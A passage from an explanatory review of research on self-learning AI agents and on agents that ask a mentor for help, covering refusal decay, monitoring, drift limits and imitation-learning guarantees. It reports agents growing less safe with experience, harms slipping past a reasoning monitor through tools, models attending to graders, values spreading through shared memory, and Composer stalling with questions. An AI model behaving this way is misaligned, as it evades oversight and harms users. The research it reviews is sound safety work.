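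A fairer comparison counts every version of the tests that the search tried. The evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435, or 32.2%, and the copies failed 833, or 24.3%. In 514 cases only the evolved agent failed, and in 242 only the copy did, so evolution also prevented some failures. Even the eight-point difference may be too high, because the search still targeted tests that the evolved agent would fail.

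Tools caused the most problems. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request instead of by default. Das and colleagues tried to catch harmful outputs with a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning before its answer goes out. With Kimi K2.5, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from rules or memory but only 55% of those from tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

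Blocking an output also leaves its cause in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether repairing a faulty note or tool also corrects those the agent derived from it, or whether the repair lasts once the agent starts learning again.

### When developers no longer choose the training data

A 2026 essay, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, argues that these problems will grow as agents do more of their learning on the job. Before release, a company can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour, but after release the agent learns from whatever work it happens to do. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulation. An agent that earns commission on travel insurance could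 change in the same way.

According to the essay, agents will also revise their values by thinking about them. The essay uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for a process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. People do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians. An agent might start because two of its goals conflict. For example, if a customer asks the booking agent to tell an airline that she was ill when she wasn't, the agent has to decide whether helpfulness or honesty matters more. If the agent has memory, its conclusion can affect every later customer instead of disappearing when the session ends.

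According to the essay, thinking about how to reach a goal already involves questioning smaller goals, and some developers deliberately encourage models to reflect on their values. These points respond to the objection that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The essay also acknowledges that other researchers disagree, and that some revisions to an agent's goals would be improvements.

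If many copies share a memory, one copy's conclusions can reach the rest. The essay draws on Alex Mallen's argument that this favours the values of copies that want long-term influence, because they, unlike a copy that only wants to finish today's bookings, have a reason to write their values into the shared memory. Their values could therefore spread even if they are rare at first. The known cases so far are indirect. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts that bring up the same persona elsewhere. There is much less evidence for these predictions about reflection and spread than for the loss of refusals.

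### Tests that describe an earlier version

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how safety test results can become outdated without any attack. Suppose a coding assistant refuses a request and the user replies that she is a security professional. Most people who say this are telling the truth, and they are happier if the assistant then helps. An assistant that learns from user satisfaction will gradually refuse less, and earlier tests of its refusals will no longer describe its behaviour. Constant testing creates another problem, because the assistant may learn from the tests how to pass them.

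Memory makes an agent harder to test even when its weights stay fixed. According to the essay on continual learning, testers can fill a memory with invented entries but would struggle to reproduce months of connected events in which one lesson led to the next.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping logs of what a system has learned and limiting how far it may drift before somebody tests it again. The limit has to apply to the total change from the tested version, because small changes can add up. Suppose each update may change the agent's behaviour on at most 0.1% of requests. After 200 updates, the agent could behave differently on up to 20% of them. At one update every five hours, the length of Cursor's training cycle, 200 updates take about six weeks. Anchoring the agent to the reference policy avoids this accumulation.

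A limit on the average change in an agent's behaviour can still allow it to become unsafe. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, an agent could go from refusing all dangerous requests to refusing none while changing its behaviour on only 0.1% of requests. Developers therefore need to measure drift separately on dangerous requests, including ones that customers rarely make.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* recommends updates that are bounded and readable. Bounded updates limit how far the agent can move from the version that the developers tested. Readable updates, such as notes in plain language, let people or monitoring software see what the agent has learned and remove it. A filter can also check what the agent kept, which is easier than guessing what it might learn from everything it sees.

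Learning on the job could then help with safety. Readable memories would show a monitor what an agent knows as well as what it is thinking. Developers could correct a mistake soon after it appeared, and an honest agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better. The essay notes that files are also easier to copy than weights, which could help an agent's personality spread. Some researchers, such as Steven Byrnes, think that opening up new fields of knowledge would require changing the weights. If so, companies would have a strong reason to give up readability for the hardest research.

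The experiments with memory only partly support this case. The coding agent whose refusals fell by 45 points had stored its lessons as text. Such a change is easier to find and reverse when the lessons are readable, but someone has to review them, and a reviewer might not be alarmed by a harmless-looking list of programming strategies.

### From test agents to frontier agents

The largest effects appeared under conditions unlike those of a leading commercial agent. The self-trained models were small and weak at refusing requests from the start, and the o3 checkpoints had no safety training. Most of the models are now old. In many of the tests, another language model judged what counted as unsafe.

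Stronger safety training seems to reduce harmful actions, but experience still makes them more frequent. In Zhao and colleagues' web test, experience from a fixed set of past tasks raised the rate of harmful actions from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. Claude's increase was smaller in percentage points, but both rates grew by about 35%. In SEABench, the newer GPT-5.6 Luna failed 30% of the selected tests and Kimi K2.5 failed 61%.

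More recent models also show signs of attending to graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. A model must be aware of a grader to side with it against the developers, but it can be aware of the grader without doing so.

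The tests could also understate the problem because they are short. Zhao and colleagues followed some agents for more than 800 steps, and safety was still declining at the end. A commercial agent may keep its memory for months and share it with thousands of copies. Such agents probably change in the same direction, at least where their memory favours finishing the job, but benchmarks can't show by how much.

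## Guarantees for agents that can ask for help

Developers can avoid an abrupt switch between the two stages by letting the agent keep asking its demonstrator, called a mentor in this role, for help. At the travel agency, the mentor is a clerk who takes over a decision whenever the booking agent asks. Under strong assumptions, an agent with a mentor can have guarantees that an agent working alone can't, even in an environment that never resets.

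### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues starts with a list of candidate policies, each describing one way in which the clerk might choose. The list may be infinite. Each candidate π has a starting weight w(π), and the weights add up to 1. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the weights. If the clerk chose the last action, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that action, then rescales. It skips this after its own actions, which aren't evidence about the clerk.
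2. It ranks the candidates by weight. It keeps a candidate if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives it.
4. It picks an action with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the agent asks the clerk, who then chooses.

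Suppose four candidates have weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and α is 5%. The third has 9/99 of the combined weight of the first three, or about 9%, so it stays. The last has 1% of the total and drops out. A smaller α keeps more candidates, which makes the agent more careful, but it asks for help more often.

Now suppose two candidates remain. One gives the early flight a probability of 0.8 and the late flight 0.2, and the other gives both 0.5. The lowest probability is 0.5 for the early flight and 0.2 for the late flight, so the agent acts by itself with probability 0.7 and asks the clerk with probability 0.3. If the 0.8 candidate is correct, the customer ends up on the late flight with probability 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26, compared with 0.2 if the clerk handled everything. An imitator that averaged the two candidates equally would buy the late flight with probability 0.35.

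The 0.26 is 1.3 times the clerk's 0.2. In general, if the agent asks with probability θ and the clerk's true policy is among the kept candidates, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the clerk were choosing. If any kept candidate gives an action zero probability, the agent never takes that action by itself.

### How often it asks and what it avoids

Cohen and colleagues prove that the clerk's true policy stays among the kept candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is that policy's starting weight. If w is one in a thousand and α is one in a million, this probability is at least 99.9%.

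They also prove that the agent asks less and less. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of actions, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most

s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

If the sum is finite, the probability of asking must approach zero, but the agent may never stop asking. For example, if θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, and the agent would ask about 200 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in its first million.

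The guarantee about safety concerns any bad event that could happen within t steps. Let q be the probability of this event if the clerk made every decision. Let p be the probability that it happens with the imitator in charge and the true policy among the kept candidates throughout. The proof shows that

q ≥ p × e^(−(t²s/p)^(1/3)).

If q is zero, p must be zero too, so the agent doesn't cause anything that the clerk would never cause. But the guarantee is very weak for events that the clerk is unlikely to cause. With two actions, two candidates with equal starting weights, and α = 0.1, s is 120,000. The clerk's chance of causing an event would then have to be below about 10⁻⁹⁹⁴⁵ to guarantee that the event has less than a 1% chance in 1,000 steps.

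This result also requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. An airline that treats automated bookings differently would violate this condition.

In practice, the imitator can perform far better than its bounds guarantee. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a simulated travel agency with three clients who need restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation has four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That gives 3¹², or 531,441, candidate policies. A client quits once some other set of preferences explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own.

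In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator averaged about 487 questions per run and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in only three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked on 1.5% of all steps but roughly 4% of the real decisions. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, as in the test, and equal starting weights, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the imitator could have asked at every step without contradicting the theorem. The problem was also easy, since the true policy was on the list and the clients' preferences never changed.

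The supervised stage can improve the bounds by raising w before the agent starts work. Because α has to be smaller than w, s grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴, so a low starting weight makes s very large. If half the candidates confidently contradict the other half at each recorded decision, each decision roughly doubles the weight of the true policy. Twenty such decisions could raise it from one in a million to nearly 1. But the records help much less if they rarely cover the situations where the candidates differ.

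### A safer anchor for later training

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the Kullback–Leibler penalty for deviating from a reference policy protects much less than it seems to if that policy only approximates a trusted person's behavior.

For example, suppose the clerks never lie to an airline. The reference policy averages two equally weighted candidates, one in which clerks never lie and one in which they lie 1% of the time, so it gives lying a probability of 0.5%. An agent that lies here adds only log(1/0.005), or about 5.3, to its divergence from the reference policy, but its divergence from the clerks themselves would be infinite.

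More examples might rule out this lie, but new situations keep appearing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that after an unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying close to an ideal Bayesian imitator. How close depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, not on how well the trusted person behaves. An imitator that has never seen the event can't rule out that people behave quite differently after it.

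One experiment tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a teacher talking to a student, and training rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. With total divergence from the original model limited to 20 over a conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it chose the original model's 88.7% of the time.

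Using the lowest probability across candidates as the reference fixes the theoretical problem. In the lying example, the lowest probability is zero, so lying carries an infinite penalty. In general, the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the clerks' true policy, as long as that policy is among the kept candidates. If the penalty leaves the agent no acceptable action, it asks for help. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues couldn't test this remedy because nobody knew how to compute this reference for a language model.

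### Avoiding catastrophe with few questions

The imitator's guarantee requires maintaining beliefs about every candidate policy. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) removes this requirement by measuring how similar a new situation is to ones the agent has already asked about.

In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying these probabilities gives the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The agent never observes these probabilities, and its only feedback is the mentor's action when it asks for help.

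The first result is a proof that asking rarely is not enough in general. Suppose a million bookings fall evenly into 10,000 kinds of situation, each with one safe action and one that causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times. Knowing the safe action in one kind of situation doesn't help the agent identify it in the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds. If it gets half of those wrong, it takes about 450,000 dangerous actions, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000. The mentor would have avoided catastrophe with certainty.

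In the proof, the number of kinds grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of decisions. If the share of decisions on which an agent asks falls towards zero, its worst-case regret therefore approaches 1, meaning that it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in some environment.

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learner could learn if there were no danger. When there are two actions, one measure of this learnability is the Littlestone dimension, d. If d is finite, some learner that sees the right answer after every guess makes at most d mistakes, whatever situations it faces. Some very simple classes have an infinite Littlestone dimension. For example, if a clerk accepts every fare below some exact price, an adversary can force unlimited mistakes by always offering a fare between the highest one the clerk is known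 to accept and the lowest one the clerk is known to refuse.

For classes like this, Plaut and colleagues use another measure, the VC dimension. This is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for a single price limit, because a policy that accepts the more expensive of two fares must also accept the cheaper one. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations come from distributions that don't concentrate too heavily on a few cases.

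Plaut and colleagues prove that, under either condition, the total regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help both approach zero as the planned number of decisions, T, grows. Total regret can shrink even though a longer run has more opportunities for catastrophe, because the developers choose the agent's settings in advance for a given T and make it more careful from the start when T is larger.

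### Transferring knowledge between similar situations

Plaut and colleagues extended this result in 2025 to agents that must also earn reward in an irreversible environment. Both versions combine an ordinary learner with a test for unfamiliar situations. The agent asks the mentor for help on about k of the T steps, chosen at random, and learns the mentor's policy from the answers. Before each action, it also finds the most similar situation in which the mentor took that action, and asks for help if that situation is more than ε away from the current one.

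The method works only if a lesson from one situation also applies to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation s, and let π(s) be the mentor's action there. For some number L, every pair of situations s and s′ must satisfy

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

If s and s′ are close, doing in s what the mentor did in s′ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in s. This fails if two situations have similar descriptions but differ in an important way. Suppose a country admits travellers only if their passports are valid for another six months. A passport that falls one day short has nearly the same expiry date as one that qualifies, so a useful measure of distance would have to place them far apart.

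The guarantee comes from multiplying the number of mistakes by the risk each one adds. With k random questions, the learner makes roughly dT/k mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The agent acts alone only within ε of a relevant example, so each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk, and the total extra risk is at most about LεdT/k. A smaller ε lowers this bound but leads to more questions, because covering the space takes on the order of 1/εⁿ examples when n numbers describe each situation.

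Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The extra risk then shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), and the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The safety guarantee extends to reward because the agent never observes the risks. The guarantee therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, and a catastrophe can be defined as the agent ending up somewhere worse than the mentor would. An agent in a worse place loses at most 1 point of reward per step, so the total loss is about T times the extra risk and again grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The agent's average reward per step then approaches the mentor's, even in an environment such as "Heaven or Hell", where a single wrong choice is permanent.

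That exponent equals 1 − 1/(2n+2), which gets very close to 1 as n grows. The share of steps on which the agent asks then falls extremely slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives:

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Exponent | Share of steps with a question, T = 1 million | T needed to reach a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 7/8 | 18% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10²² |
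| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

A booking depends on far more than ten numbers, so this guarantee would spare the agency almost none of the agent's requests for help. Real situations may occupy a small part of the space, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples could improve the bounds significantly. The agent in the theorem starts with no examples, so it has to cover the whole space by asking for help.

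### Doing better than the mentor

Both the imitator and the agent of Plaut and colleagues learn only from the mentor's choices, so they avoid the problems of learning from their own outputs. However, they are guaranteed only to perform close to the mentor's level. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that also learns from the observed results of its own actions and can do better than its adviser.

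Kosoy calls a state a trap if entering it causes a loss that the agent can never make up. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have at least a small probability ε of taking an optimal action. A clerk who finds the best route only one time in twenty would qualify if she never did anything disastrous.

The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the adviser behaves. At the start of each time interval, it samples one hypothesis in proportion to its current probability, then follows the best policy for that hypothesis during the interval. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If so, it takes the action, which can't lead into a trap because the adviser never enters one. Otherwise it delegates the decision to the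 adviser. The agent updates the hypotheses' probabilities using everything it observes and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

The safety check resembles the imitator's rule, since both agents refuse to take an action on their own if, under a remaining hypothesis, the mentor would never take it. But Kosoy's agent doesn't copy how often the adviser takes an action, so once it has established that the clerk's occasional route is both safe and best, it can choose that route every time.

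Kosoy measures how far ahead the agent plans with H = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The average loss per step, compared with the best possible policy, shrinks as H^(−1/4), and the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4). Planning 10,000 times further ahead therefore leads to only about ten times as many delegations. These exponents are much better than those for large n in the table, but the proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. The bounds also grow as N^(1.5), where N is the number of hypotheses, so going from ten hypotheses to a thousand multiplies them by about 1,000.

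*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) takes an approach between the two and inspired the imitator's use of the lowest probability. Its agent seeks reward but is pessimistic about what it doesn't know. It comes to perform at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. The paper gives only an informal argument that such an agent would significantly outperform some mentors.

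### When the assumptions fail

The imitator's guarantees require the clerk's true policy to be on its list of candidates, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong. If the true policy is missing, the failure could be hard to notice. Suppose clerks avoid an airport whenever a colleague warns them about fog, but the agent's records omit the warnings. The candidate that fits the records best might avoid the airport at random on one day in five. Once it is the only candidate left, there is no disagreement to make the agent ask for help, even though the agent will often send people into the fog. The developers also have to set α below w without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for estimating w.

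The mentor also has to be safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe in some application, it may be better to avoid the application. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a learner that decides which expert answers to request while still learning how to correct them. Its guarantee counts both unnecessary questions and errors made while learning. The proof assumes that one fixed rule gives the best correction for each expert, and a bound on accumulated error doesn't rule out a single disastrous answer.

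Even a good mentor may not answer in time. If a held seat expires in twenty minutes and the clerk is asleep, the agent has to act or let the seat go, and either could be irreversible. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the mentor chooses within the same step. Frequent interruptions are also a problem. Cohen and colleagues describe a system that, once it starts asking, continues until its estimated error falls below a second, lower threshold. The mentor answers more questions in total but is interrupted less often.

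An agent must also recognize that it needs help. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure distances between situations perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, still an open problem. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a weaker language model that can hand a task to a stronger one while it is still writing its answer. Shaikh's simplest rule compares finishing alone with handing over at once. At the final step, it hands over if the model's estimated chance of success is below

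q − c/L,

where q is the stronger model's chance of success, c is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of a wrong answer. If q is 90% and c is a tenth of L, the threshold is 80%.

Suppose the weaker model estimates its chance of success at 95% when it is actually 40%. It finishes the task alone, with an expected loss of 0.6L. Handing over would have lost 0.1L to the transfer and 0.1L to the stronger model's errors, so the bad estimate raises the user's expected loss by 0.4L. Shaikh proves a bound on the excess loss that depends on how well calibrated the estimates are, and concludes that improving them matters more than improving the rule. The model has to learn these estimates from runs with known results, so it still needs a source of correct answers.

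Shaikh tested the idea with two Qwen coding models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Handing over to the larger model partway through an answer gave better results for the same amount of computation than waiting for a complete answer before deciding whether to hand over. The test used a constant threshold, although the theory recommends one that changes. A stronger model may also share the smaller model's mistakes, which makes it a less reliable mentor than the theorems assume.

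Computation is another obstacle. Plaut, Zhu and Russell approximate the class of possible mentor policies with a finite set. For a class with VC dimension d and an approximation error of ε, the set may contain up to (41/ε)^d policies. With d = 10 and an error of 0.1%, that limit is about 10⁴⁶, and the algorithm has to keep a weight for each policy in the set. One shortcut is to train a few networks and ask for help when they disagree. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

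### Agents that can ask but often don't

Commercial coding agents already have ways to ask questions. They decide when to ask by their own judgment, so none of these guarantees applies to them. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested that judgment with 300 software and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each task and gave the agent a tool for asking about them. Another language model played the human, answering only questions about the missing information. The table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts:

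| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The drop is so large partly because an agent fails if it leaves even one gap unresolved. On database tasks, Claude asked about 61% of the gaps. Many gaps also become visible only during the work. When Claude could read the task but not explore the database, it found just 11% of the gaps. A booking agent might likewise learn only at the payment page that it doesn't know whose card to use.

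All four models are now old, and it seems that agents can be trained to ask for help. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, rewarding questions about missing information and penalizing irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database tasks. The penalty matters because an agent can also ask too much, as Composer did when it used clarifying questions to put off risky edits.

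An agent that knows every relevant fact may still need to ask for permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, such as moving a file to the trash, where the user can restore it, or deleting it permanently. Making the action irreversible lowered the share of cases in which a model would go ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. More than half of the paired scenarios also differed in some other way, so these estimates are not very precise.

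All ten models stopped to ask less often when they had to carry out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. An agency that asked its booking agent when it would consult a clerk could therefore be falsely reassured. The best response in these scenarios was also often unclear. Three computer science students labelled the 156 scenarios independently, and on 70 of them only two of the three students agreed.

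The models did much better with explicit rules. When a written policy determined the right decision, the three models Pochampally tested chose correctly 97% to 100% of the time, with each type of decision weighted equally. The travel agency could require its agent to ask before buying any non-refundable ticket, and the agent would probably comply. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance, whereas the theorems also cover dangers nobody foresaw, if their assumptions hold.
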